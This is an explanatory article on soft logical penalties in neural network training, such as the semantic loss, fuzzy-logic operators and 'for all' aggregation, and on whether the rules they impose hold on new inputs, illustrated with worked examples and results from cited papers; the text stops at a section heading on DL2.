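# Do soft logical penalties in training produce rules that generalize?

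## What a soft rule penalty is, and what it means for a rule to generalize

A soft logical penalty is an extra term in a neural network's training loss that grows as the network's outputs break a rule written beforehand, such as "every shark is a fish" or "exactly one label is true". Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the loss small, so the penalty steers the network towards outputs that obey the rule, just as the rest of the loss steers it towards outputs that match the labels. After training, the penalty is no longer applied, and nothing checks the network's predictions against the rule. Whether predictions on new inputs obey the rule has to be tested, and the answer depends heavily on which inputs one tries.

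The technique belongs to neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. *CG4AI* (2026), a paper on training models under constraints, describes penalty terms as the most common way to add constraints to learning. These terms are easy to implement, but they cannot guarantee that the trained model will satisfy the constraint, and their strength needs careful tuning.

### One rule as a training term

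*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses as its running example the rule that if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward, written (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward. A network takes an image of the road and outputs a probability for each of the three statements in the rule. Of the eight ways to set these statements to true or false, seven make the rule true and are called its satisfying assignments. The rule is broken only when the light is green, the road is clear and the car does not move forward.

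Suppose the network gives "green" a probability of 0.9, "clear" 0.8 and "forward" 0.3. If the three are independent, the forbidden combination has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. That number could itself serve as a penalty. If training raises "forward" to 0.9, it drops to about 0.07. A widely used alternative, the semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that outputs sampled from the model satisfy the rule; here it would fall from 0.70 to 0.07. Either way the whole objective has the form

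total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

where the task loss measures the mismatch with the labels and λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 0 the rule has no influence. As λ grows, the optimizer gives up more of the fit to the labels in exchange for fewer violations. Bortolotti and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments with the semantic loss.

The penalty is computed from probabilities, but a user of the model sees decisions, which are usually made by calling a statement true when its probability passes 0.5. The satisfaction rate is the share of the resulting predictions that obey the rule. It can change differently from the penalty. With "forward" at 0.55 in the example, the prediction obeys the rule, although the forbidden combination still has a probability of about 0.32.

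Most rules in this literature cover many cases at once. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), defines the constraints of a learning problem as sentences that specify which outputs make sense for each data point. An example is "For every image x, if x shows a shark then x shows a fish." The labels may be incomplete, or missing for some of the data.

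### Soft penalties and hard enforcement

The alternative is hard enforcement, in which a layer or a search procedure makes rule-breaking outputs impossible at prediction time. The semantic probabilistic layer, for example, sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and scales up the rest. In the driving example, the seven permitted combinations would roughly double in probability. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) instead moves the network's output to a nearby point where the most probable values obey the rule. In its worked example, the rule requires a shape to be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and another colour 0.5. The layer changes these to 0.405 and 0.395.

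Some applications need a guarantee that the model will follow the rules. A system that recommends drug combinations must never pair two drugs with a known contraindication, and as Konathala and colleagues point out, one violation invalidates a prediction however accurate the model is on average. Methods that provide this guarantee have usually been slow. On a pathfinding benchmark with 30 × 30 maps, the older exact methods in their comparison ran out of time, and the approximate methods produced valid paths less than 7% of the time. CASPER produced valid paths every time, so guarantees may be becoming practical for larger problems.

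Soft penalties remain popular partly because they can use unlabelled data. Computing the penalty requires only the network's outputs and the rule, so an unlabelled image still provides a training signal. Giunchiglia and colleagues see this and learning from fewer examples as the main attractions of loss-based methods, which cannot guarantee outputs that satisfy the rule.

A penalty also adds no computation after training, since there is no solver to run or circuit to evaluate. Sometimes the rule can't be applied after training at all. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, trained a grammar parser for one language with constraints that came from English translations of the training sentences. New sentences come without translations, so any benefit must come from the trained parameters.

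Another reason to use soft penalties is that they tolerate faulty rules better. Bortolotti and colleagues asked language models to turn written descriptions into logical formulas, some of which were wrong, then trained networks with them. On a task named chx, a network with one wrong formula in a hard layer had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) of 0.00. With the same formula as a soft penalty, the score was 0.48, compared with 0.57 for a network with no rule.

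The limits of this tolerance depend on the kind of mistake. Formulas that permitted too much lowered the satisfaction rate only slightly, but one that permitted only 2% of the legitimate assignments lowered it from 0.66 to 0.42, measured against the correct rule. Training on the labels moved the network towards assignments that the penalty moved it away from, and the resulting compromise fit neither the labels nor the penalty well.

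### Four tests of generalization

A claim that a rule "generalizes" can mean several things, and they differ in how much of the new situation training has already covered.

The easiest test uses new inputs from the training distribution, such as more road photographs from the same cameras in the same city. Even then, success isn't guaranteed. Ganchev and colleagues warned that parameters that satisfy the constraints on the training text might not satisfy them on a test corpus. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) gives a simple numerical example in which a network must fit a curve that never changes direction. The penalty, which checked the slope on a fixed grid of points, fell to zero, yet violations persisted between those points. The network had overfitted the grid points, much as a network can overfit its labels.

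The next kind of input is off-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source or process than the training data, such as night-time photographs after training on daytime ones. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of adding symbolic solvers to neural networks, compares methods on constraint problems whose difficulty shifts between training and testing. Neural solvers that look nearly perfect on familiar problems do far worse on the shifted ones, and repeated sampling with voting still leaves some violations. A system that passes the constraints to a logic solver satisfies all of them, given what its network perceived. The comparison concerns neural solvers in general, so it applies only indirectly to soft penalties, but it suggests that a good score on familiar data is weak evidence of how a method will perform on unfamiliar data.

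A harder requirement is that the rule hold for new entities. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) uses the rule "if X smokes and X influences Y, then Y smokes", with John and Mary as the only people. Filling in the names gives four concrete instances, and adding a third person, Ann, brings the total to nine. A penalty that covers only John and Mary does not apply to the five instances that involve Ann. A network that stores separate parameters for each person could satisfy the original four and have no basis for satisfying the new ones. A network that uses general features of people is more likely to satisfy them, because what it has learned about John may also apply to Ann.

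The most demanding test changes the rule itself. A researcher might train with "every shark is a fish" and then ask about "every trout is a fish", or keep the content and change the logical form. For example, the driving rule is equivalent to "if the road is clear and the car does not move forward, the light is not green". For a classifier with three fixed outputs, this rewording tests nothing new, since any assignment that satisfies one version satisfies the other. But a language model takes sentences as input, so the two versions are different inputs and the model may treat them differently.

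### Accuracy, satisfaction and learning the rule

Accuracy is usually measured one output at a time, but a rule constrains several outputs together. If a prediction has twenty parts, each independently correct 95% of the time, all twenty are correct in only about 36% of predictions. If any single error breaks the rule, the model has a satisfaction rate of about 36% despite its 95% accuracy.

Bortolotti and colleagues measured both quantities on 18 tasks, with and without the semantic loss. Four of the tasks show the range of outcomes when the formula is the correct one:

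| Task | Accuracy, no penalty | Satisfaction rate, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | Satisfaction rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| sudoku | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| kand-logic | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| fashion | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On sushi, the penalty greatly increased the satisfaction rate, while accuracy fell slightly. On kand-logic, it changed almost nothing, and four in five predictions still broke the rule. The fashion network's predictions satisfied the rule even without a penalty, presumably because training on the labels was enough. Its satisfaction rate of 1.00 is therefore not evidence that the penalty worked, and a penalty's effect should be measured against the same network trained without one.

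A model can also satisfy a rule without predicting well. Seven of the eight assignments satisfy the driving rule, so a model that guessed at random would satisfy it 87.5% of the time. A model that always predicted "forward" would satisfy it 100% of the time but drive through red lights. Something similar happened on the chx task, where one language model produced a formula with a single satisfying assignment. The network trained on that formula satisfied the correct rule in 86% of its predictions, not far below the 91% for the network without a penalty, but its F1 score fell from 0.57 to 0.16.

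A network can reach a high satisfaction rate in two other ways that are harder to notice. It can satisfy "if P then Q" vacuously, by making P false everywhere. It can also satisfy a rule while giving the intermediate variables, or concepts, the wrong meaning, which is called a reasoning shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats these shortcuts as a property of the constraints, which may permit mappings from inputs to concepts other than the intended one. Accuracy, rule satisfaction, and satisfaction for the intended reason therefore need to be measured separately.

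### Where the method came from

Building rules into neural networks goes back at least to KBANN, a 1989 system that Giunchiglia and colleagues describe, in which the rules determined the network's wiring. Soft penalties come more directly from work on language processing in the 2000s.

Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012), in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*, scored each candidate output by the model's ordinary score minus a penalty for every violation:

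score = Σ wᵢφᵢ(x, y) − Σ ρₖdₖ(x, y)

Here the first sum is the learned score of output y for input x, dₖ measures how badly y violates constraint k, and ρₖ is the weight on that violation. Setting ρₖ to infinity made the constraint hard. This penalty applied at prediction time, during the search for the best output. A penalty weighted by λ in a training loss applies only to the training inputs, so no value of λ, however large, makes the constraint hard at prediction time.

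Posterior regularization, the method of Ganchev and colleagues, moved the constraints into training. It penalized the distance between the model's distribution over outputs and the nearest distribution that met the constraints, and it could do so on unlabelled text. The constraints had to hold only on average. For instance, a constraint might require the expected number of verbs in a sentence to be at least one, which still lets a tagger give some probability to taggings with no verb.

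Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, extended this to deep networks. At each training step, they built a "teacher" from the current network by lowering the probability of outputs that broke the rules. They then trained the network, the "student", to match both the labels and the teacher. One rule was that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the sentiment of B. Other rules, used in a system that tags names of people and organizations, excluded impossible tag sequences and favoured giving items in a list the same category.

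Hu and colleagues tested the student without the rules and the teacher with them, so their results give an early estimate of how much of a rule's benefit the parameters can hold. On sentiment, the plain network reached 87.2% accuracy, the student 88.8% and the teacher 89.3%, so the student kept about three quarters of the gain. On name tagging, the F1 scores (out of 100) were 89.55, 89.93 and 91.18, so the student kept less than a quarter. Hu and colleagues attributed the larger gap to the form of the rules, which linked neighbouring tags and separate items and so favoured deciding them all jointly. Accuracy and F1 do not measure how often the student's own outputs obeyed the rules.

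Others wrote the rule directly into the loss. In 2012, Diligenti and colleagues did this for first-order rules with a differentiable term that could be added to any loss. In 2017, Stewart and Ermon trained networks to detect objects using only constraints instead of direct labels, but they had to design each loss by hand. Xu and colleagues automated the translation of rules into losses with the semantic loss in 2018, and a year later Fischer and colleagues did the same in DL2 for rules that compare numerical quantities.

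## Semantic loss: penalizing the probability of breaking the rule

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined the semantic loss for any rule that joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". The network supplies one probability pᵢ for each variable. The definition treats these probabilities as the biases of separate coins, with one flip per variable. The probability of any one assignment is then a product, and adding up the products for all the satisfying assignments gives the probability of obeying the rule, whose negative logarithm is the loss:

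semantic loss = −log Σ ( Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ) )

The sum runs over the satisfying assignments. For each assignment, the first product covers the variables it sets to true and the second covers those it sets to false.

Take the rule "exactly one label is true" and a network whose three outputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Three assignments satisfy the rule:

| Label that is true | Calculation | Probability |
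|---|---|---|
| first | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.336 |
| second | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.096 |
| third | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.056 |

They add up to 0.488, so the loss is −log 0.488, or about 0.72. The other 0.512 is the 0.224 probability that no label is true plus the 0.288 probability that two or three are.

Raising the first output by a small amount δ increases the satisfying probability by 0.18δ. Raising the second or third by δ decreases it by 0.24δ or 0.26δ, respectively. A training step on the penalty alone would therefore raise the first output and lower the other two, even if the second label were correct. For this rule, the penalty reinforces whichever label the network already rates most probable.

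### The axioms behind the formula

Xu and colleagues derived the formula from a list of properties they thought a logical penalty should have. They proved that only this formula and its multiples have all of those properties, and the penalty weight λ absorbs any constant factor.

The first property is monotonicity, which means that if one rule implies another, the stricter rule has at least as large a loss. For example, "exactly one label is true" implies "at least one label is true". With the outputs above, the weaker rule holds with probability 0.776 and has a loss of only 0.25. Equivalent formulas always get the same loss because each implies the other, so the two wordings of the driving rule produce the same penalty and gradients. Translations of logic into fuzzy truth values often lack this property.

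Under the identity axiom, the loss must be zero when a rule fixes every variable and each output is exactly the 0 or 1 that the rule assigns. Together with monotonicity, this means that any prediction made up only of 0s and 1s has zero loss if it satisfies the rule, even if the prediction is wrong.

A third axiom requires the loss for the one-variable rule "X is true" to be proportional to −log p, the cross-entropy loss that classifiers already use for a label. A label is thus a very simple rule. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) extends this point to language models, where standard next-token training minimizes the semantic loss of a rule that joins the observed tokens with "and".

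These axioms don't determine how to handle "or", so Xu and colleagues added two more. If two rules share no variables, the loss for "both hold" must be the sum of their losses. If two rules cannot both be true, K^(−loss) for "one or the other holds" must be the sum of their K^(−loss) values, for some constant K. Since a rule that is always true has zero loss, K^(−loss) then obeys the standard axioms of probability, and the loss has to be a negative log-probability.

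The theorem's last axiom is close to its conclusion, which makes the result less surprising. The forbidden probability, 0.512 in the example, also respects implication and gives equivalent formulas the same value, but it doesn't match cross-entropy on single labels when used as a penalty. The theorem is about the penalty and implies nothing about how a trained network behaves on new inputs.

### Computing the loss with a circuit

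Adding up the probabilities of the satisfying assignments by hand works for ten classes, since only ten assignments satisfy the exactly-one rule. A rule over 40 variables has about a trillion assignments to check. Computer scientists call this kind of sum weighted model counting, and they speed it up by reusing partial results.

For the exactly-one rule, one can go through the labels in order and track the probability that none so far is true and the probability that exactly one is. After the first label, these are 0.4 and 0.6. After the second, they are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. After the third, the probability of exactly one is 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.488, as before. This method takes work proportional to the number of labels, whereas writing out every product takes work proportional to the square of that number.

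Compilers from automated reasoning find such shortcuts for other rules. They turn the formula into a circuit of AND and OR gates whose inputs are the variables and their negations. If each AND is replaced with multiplication, each OR with addition, and the inputs with pᵢ for a variable and 1 − pᵢ for its negation, the top gate outputs the probability that the rule is satisfied.

This replacement is correct only for some circuits. Multiplying is valid if the inputs to an AND gate share no variables, and adding is valid if at most one input to an OR gate can be true at a time. The usual way to write the exactly-one rule, "at least one label is true, and no two are true together", meets neither condition. Making the replacement directly in that version gives 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.5, or about 2.18, which is too large to be a probability.

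A second pass computes the gradient from the top down. It starts with 1 at the top gate, passes the number unchanged through each addition, and at each multiplication gate multiplies it by the values of the other inputs. In the example, "the first label is true" receives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, while "the first label is false" receives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The difference, 0.18, is the sensitivity given earlier. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit, and compilation happens only once, before training.

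However, the circuit can be exponentially larger than the rule. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, observe that most practical rules contain enough repeated sub-problems to keep the circuit manageable. For example, the rule "exactly k of these n variables are true" has a huge number of satisfying assignments but takes only quadratic time. For other rules, no one knows how to find a compact circuit. A general solution is unlikely because, as Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, no network of polynomial size can answer all such queries unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

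When Bortolotti and colleagues adapted an existing collection of combinatorial problems for their experiments, they had to discard those whose circuits grew too large. Approximate methods can treat parts of a rule as if they were independent, but the penalty then no longer corresponds exactly to the rule.

### What the independence assumption costs

Treating outputs as independent makes the circuit computation possible, but it also changes which predictions the penalty favours. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not be on together. If the outputs are independent, the satisfying probability is 1 − p(red) × p(green), which reaches 1 only when at least one of the two probabilities is zero. When the input doesn't show which lamp is on, a sensible prediction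 might give "red alone" and "green alone" equal chances. Independent outputs can't represent that prediction, because setting both to 0.5 also gives a 0.25 chance that both lamps are on. The penalty is then −ln(0.75), or about 0.29.

Van Krieken and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Independent outputs minimize the semantic loss only if some of them are exactly 0 or 1 and those values guarantee the rule whatever the others turn out to be. The number of outputs that must be certain depends on the rule. For the driving rule, being certain of "forward" is enough. For the exactly-one rule, changing any single variable breaks the rule, so every output has to be 0 or 1, and the penalty reaches zero only when the network is completely certain of one label.

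The minima can also lie far apart. If a classifier moves in a straight line from certainty about the first label to certainty about the second, the loss is zero at both ends but rises to 0.69 halfway, where the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Van Krieken and colleagues showed that the loss is convex, meaning free of such barriers, only for rules that fix the values of certain variables. Their analysis covers the space of output probabilities, and the path through a real network's parameters may be easier or harder.

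Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, disputed the diagnosis. They built the traffic light from pairs of handwritten digits, with a 1 for "on" and a 0 for "off", and told the network only whether each pair obeyed the rule. A network with independent outputs learned to recognize both lamps almost perfectly when some of the pairs broke the rule, but it predicted "both off" for every input when those pairs were removed. They concluded that leaving out negative examples causes the harmful bias. They added that the criticism does not apply to semi-supervised learning, where the penalty accompanies an ordinary loss on labelled data.

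In reply, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) used a task whose labels don't determine which digit is which. The network takes two digits as input, each 0 or 1, and is trained only on whether they differ, so swapping all the 0s and 1s would fit the labels equally well. All 20 training runs learned to predict the label, but 11 confidently swapped the digits.

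A network with one output for each of the four digit pairs learned to give both valid readings equal probability. It needed a different loss because, even without the independence assumption, the usual loss tends to favor whichever reading starts out slightly more probable.

The two sides are partly describing different situations. If the rule is correct, every real input obeys it, so a soft penalty on unlabelled data never includes a negative example. The labelled data have to supply the missing information. Independent outputs may cause little harm when they do, but otherwise the network is likely to become certain for no good reason.

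One way around the problem is to generate the outputs in several steps. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the variables hidden and reveals them gradually. It assumes the variables are independent within each step, which keeps the circuits usable, but later steps depend on the values already revealed.

### Models that generate one token at a time

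Each token a language model produces depends on the ones before it, which makes the exact semantic loss far harder to compute than it would be if the outputs were independent. Even finding the probability that the fifth word is "not" requires a sum over every possible sequence of the first four words, and a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows a trillion of these.

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, avoid this sum by looking only at the neighbourhood of an output that the model actually produces. Their method has four steps:

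1. Sample a complete sequence from the model.
2. At each position in turn, substitute every possible token while keeping the rest of the sequence fixed, and have the model score all the resulting sequences.
3. Rescale the scores at each position so that they add up to 1. This gives the probability of each token there, given all the other tokens in the sample.
4. Treat these probabilities as independent, feed them into the rule's circuit and take the negative logarithm of the result.

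The traffic light example shows why this is better than assuming independence from the start. Suppose a model generates one lamp after the other, producing "red alone" half the time and "green alone" half the time. If the sample is "red alone", the model gives no probability to turning green on as well, or to turning red off, so the estimated probability of obeying the rule is 1 and the penalty is zero. The same holds if the sample is "green alone", so the model can remain uncertain between two valid outputs without being penalized.

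The method takes more computation than a single pass through the model. For a 9 × 9 Sudoku grid with nine options per cell, the model must score 729 grids, although it can score them in parallel. The method is also a local approximation.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the approximation with the full distribution of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread, was 80.89 bits for GPT-2 and averaged 35.08 bits for the approximation. Near the sampled sentence, the two distributions were similar, with an average divergence of 4.8 bits. The penalty therefore mostly affects sentences similar to those the model already tends to write, and a violation that occurs only in rare, very different sentences would seldom influence training. Ahmed and colleagues used the method to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text.

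### Is the gain due to the rule or to confidence?

The best-known results for the semantic loss come from classifying images with few labels. Xu and colleagues took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, kept the labels of 100 training images and removed the rest. They trained a network with the usual loss on the labelled images and added the semantic loss of the rule "exactly one digit class is true". They then measured accuracy on 10,000 new images, averaged over ten runs:

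| Training method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.5% | 94.3% |
| Self-training | 72.6% | 87.4% |
| Entropy penalty | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Semantic loss | 98.4% | 98.8% |

The improvement of about 20 percentage points with 100 labels is large for a rule that contains no information about what digits look like. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy with 100 labels rose from 69.5% to 86.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy with 4,000 labels rose from 77.1% to 81.8% in a single run.

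Xu and colleagues tuned the penalty weight on a separate validation set of 10,000 images, a hundred times the number of labelled training images. The size of the validation set probably mattered little, since a weight of 0.005 was always the best or close to it.

The most informative comparison is with the entropy penalty, which achieved about nine tenths of the gain without using any logical formula. It rewards the network for concentrating its probability on a few classes. This helps because images of the same class tend to form clusters, and a network trained to be confident about the unlabelled images tends to place its decision boundaries in the gaps between clusters.

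The semantic loss encourages the same thing, since under the independence assumption the loss for the exactly-one rule reaches zero only when the outputs are completely certain. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 and then chooses one always obeys the rule, but its semantic loss is about 0.95 because the loss treats the ten outputs as independent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that softmax, the standard final layer of a classifier, already enforces the exactly-one rule. They attribute the benefit on unlabelled images to the pressure to make confident predictions.

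The remaining two points are not trivial, since the error rate falls from 3.7% to 1.6%. But they can't simply be credited to the rule, because the two penalties differ in how hard they push the model at each level of certainty, and that alone could affect accuracy.

Self-training also relied on the network's confidence, but it did worse than using no unlabelled images at all. It gave a fixed label to any image that the network classified with more than 95% probability. The semantic loss adjusts predictions gradually, so a mistaken guess on one image can still change as the network learns from others. Xu and colleagues found that some images which the original network had confidently misclassified ended up in the correct class.

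Training with full labels gives another reason to doubt that the rule itself improved accuracy. With every MNIST label, the network scored 99.34% without the semantic loss and 99.36% with it. In Bortolotti and colleagues' fully labelled experiments on CIFAR-10, the rate at which the networks obeyed the rule rose from 0.94 to 0.99, but the F1 score fell from 0.87 to 0.85. On Sudoku, however, the F1 score rose from 0.74 to 0.85, perhaps because the Sudoku rule carries much more information about the correct answer.

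A network can more easily be confident in an invalid output when the rule is complicated. For example, a network that ranks four items can be certain of every individual output and still put two items in first place. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues warn that an entropy penalty can make a network confident in invalid outputs of this kind, while the semantic loss may leave it undecided among valid ones. They therefore combine the semantic loss with an entropy penalty that covers only the valid outputs.

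In Xu and colleagues' experiment on finding routes through a small grid, the share of valid routes rose from 7% to 70%. This result is therefore better evidence that the rule itself helped, although they did not compare it with an entropy penalty.

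## Fuzzy logic and inequality losses

The semantic loss needs a circuit for the whole rule, and for some rules that circuit is too large to build. A second family of penalties avoids this by translating a rule one connective at a time. Each statement in the rule gets a number, and each "and", "or", "not" and "if-then" becomes a short calculation on those numbers, so the computation grows only with the length of the rule. But the result usually isn't the probability that the rule holds, and it can depend on how the rule is written.

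### Three translations of "and", "or" and "if-then"

Most of these translations come from fuzzy logic, which mathematicians developed for vague statements such as "this person is tall". A truth value of 0 means completely false and 1 means completely true. "Not a" is 1 − a. The three best-known versions differ in the other connectives:

| Version | a and b | a or b | if a then c |
|---|---|---|---|
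| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ac |
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | the larger of a and b | the larger of 1 − a and c |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | a + b, but at most 1 | 1 − a + c, but at most 1 |

All three agree with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1. In between they can differ a lot. Take the driving rule again, (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward, with "green" at 0.9, "clear" at 0.8 and "forward" at 0.3. The last three columns give the gradient, meaning how fast the rule's truth value changes as each input rises:

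| Version | "green and clear" | Whole rule | Gradient for green | Gradient for clear | Gradient for forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.72 | 0.496 | −0.56 | −0.63 | 0.72 |
| Gödel | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.70 | 0.60 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The penalty is typically 1 minus the truth value, or the truth value's negative logarithm. Here the product version gives exactly the probability of satisfying the rule, so its negative logarithm equals the earlier semantic loss of 0.70. The truth value and the probability match because each statement appears only once in the rule, and they generally differ when statements repeat.

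### Where the gradient disappears

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, examined how each operator affects the training signal. The Gödel version passes a gradient to at most one input, as the zeros in the table show. The same is true of any combination of such operators, so each training step would adjust at most one part of a rule with a thousand parts.

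The Łukasiewicz version has either strong gradients or none. If "green" and "clear" are both 0.6 and "forward" is 0.3, then "green and clear" has a truth value of only 0.2, so the rule counts as completely true, and the penalty and its gradient are both zero. But with the usual cutoff of 0.5, the network's outputs mean that the light is green, the road is clear and the car does not go forward, which breaks the rule.

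The product version nearly always has some gradient, but the gradient is weak when the conjunction is furthest from true. The gradient of ab with respect to a is b, so it is close to zero when both values are. Taking the logarithm fixes this, since the gradient of log(ab) with respect to a is 1/a.

"If-then" causes the most trouble, because there are two ways to repair a broken implication: raise the conclusion c or lower the condition a. The product formula 1 − a + ac does both, raising the conclusion in proportion to a and lowering the condition in proportion to 1 − c. Fuzzy logicians often prefer another kind of implication, which counts as fully true whenever a is no larger than c. When a is larger, the product version of this implication equals c/a. For the rule "all ravens are black", an object with "raven" at 0.1 and "black" at 0 therefore gets a gradient of 10 towards "black", although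 it is almost certainly not a raven. The Gödel version equals c when a is larger, so it raises the conclusion and never lowers the condition.

### Equivalent rules with different losses

Unlike the semantic loss, fuzzy translations often give equivalent formulas different values. The exactly-one rule can be a list of permitted cases ("only the first label is true, or only the second, or only the third") or a set of requirements ("at least one label is true, and no two are true together"). With outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true probability of satisfying the rule is 0.51, if the outputs are independent. The fuzzy truth values are:

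| Version | List of permitted cases | Set of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Gödel | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Xu and colleagues tried to add a fuzzy baseline to their experiments on digits with few labels. They used Łukasiewicz operators to write the exactly-one rule in two ways. The first encoding had a value of 1 whatever the network predicted, so it provided no gradient. The second stayed within 0.01 of 1, and they could not get a useful signal from it by tuning, so they left out the results.

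The second encoding, the set of requirements, failed because the outputs of a softmax layer always satisfy it. The outputs add up to 1, so "at least one label is true" is always completely true. For any two outputs a and b, "not both" has the value (1 − a) + (1 − b), capped at 1. That sum can't be less than 1, so "not both" is always completely true as well. Even a network that gives all ten digits a probability of 0.1 satisfies every requirement perfectly.

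The first encoding is more puzzling because the three-label formula in the paper's appendix actually describes "exactly two labels are true". Its Łukasiewicz truth value is always 0 for softmax outputs, so a penalty of 1 minus the truth value would stay constant at 1. A penalty based on a correct list of permitted cases would have provided some signal. In the example above, that penalty raises the first output and lowers the other two, much as the semantic loss does. It becomes constant only when no output exceeds 0.5. An error in the formula may therefore explain part of this well-known failure, although the other encoding shows that the underlying problem is real.

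How a rule is written can also affect whether training gets stuck. The rule "if a then b, otherwise c" can be written as "(a and b) or (not a and c)". Van Krieken and colleagues found that with Gödel operators, following the gradient of this version always led to a solution. When they tried a formula that, apart from swapped letters, is the same rule written as "(not a or b) and (a or c)", only 88.8% of random starting points led to a solution. In the other cases, a could move to 0.5 and then flip back and forth, while b and c received no gradient.

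A theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas, which Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, suggests that no choice of operator will remove the problem. No "and" defined on real numbers has all three of these properties: "A and A" has the same value as A, the grouping of a long conjunction doesn't matter, and raising any part always raises the whole. The minimum lacks the third property, and the product lacks the first, since repeating a statement with a truth value of 0.5 lowers the result to 0.25. Any "and" whose gradient reaches every part must therefore give different values to some equivalent formulas. The theorem doesn't apply to the semantic loss, which depends on which statements the two sides share as well as on their values.

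### "For all" as an average

Rules that begin with "for every x" need one more operator. *Logic Tensor Networks*, a widely used framework whose 2020 paper shares its name, represents each property of an object by a neural network that outputs a truth value. It evaluates the rule on every available object and combines the results with an aggregation operator. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which uses loan applications as its example, gives the usual formula for n objects with truth values u₁ to uₙ:

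truth of "for all" = 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

The number p controls the strictness. Suppose a rule is completely true for 99 images and completely false for one. With p = 1, the formula is an ordinary average and gives 0.99. With p = 2 it gives 0.90, and with p = 6 about 0.54. As p grows, the result approaches the minimum, which is 0. Only the minimum matches the logical meaning of "for all", under which a single exception makes the statement false. *sLTN* (2026), a version of the framework, uses p = 2 by default and keeps the minimum as a strict setting for debugging and evaluation.

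There are good reasons to train with the softer version. The minimum sends the entire gradient to the worst case, which may be a legitimate exception, such as a raven painted red. The Łukasiewicz "for all" is even less practical, because it has a gradient only when the average truth value exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is over 98% for a batch of 64. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that, for truth values drawn at random, the chance of this is 1 in n!, or about 1 in 3.6 million for ten objects.

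They then tested the operators on MNIST with labels for 1% of the images. The rules linked pairs of images, for instance "if x and y are both zeros, they show the same digit". Without rules, the network recognized 95.2% of the test digits. Changing only the "for all" operator gave these results:

| "For all" operator | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms (log-product) | 96.3% |
| Formula above with p = 2 | 96.2% |
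| Minimum | 86.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 78.2% |

A bad choice was therefore much worse than having no rules. The choice of "if-then" operator also mattered, and the Gödel form that never lowers the condition's truth value reached only 90.5%. Among the logics that took all their operators from one family, the product version did best, at 96.5%. Mixing operators from different families and using more rules gave the best result overall, 98.0%, but the mixture breaks some of the usual logical laws. These figures measure accuracy on digits, not how often the network's predictions obeyed the rules. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) again recommends the log-product for "for all" and calls for a proper empirical comparison of different ways to add logical knowledge.

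Whatever the operator, the formula is evaluated only on the objects in the current batch. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that this makes the computation unsound, since the same rule gets different truth values on different batches. If a network breaks a rule on 1% of inputs, a random batch of 64 contains no violation about 53% of the time. At 0.1%, that rises to 94%. Such a batch gets a perfect score even with the minimum, so the network learns nothing from it about the remaining violations. Going through all the training data catches more of them, but a rule about every image also covers images that nobody has collected.

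### DL2: distances instead of truth values

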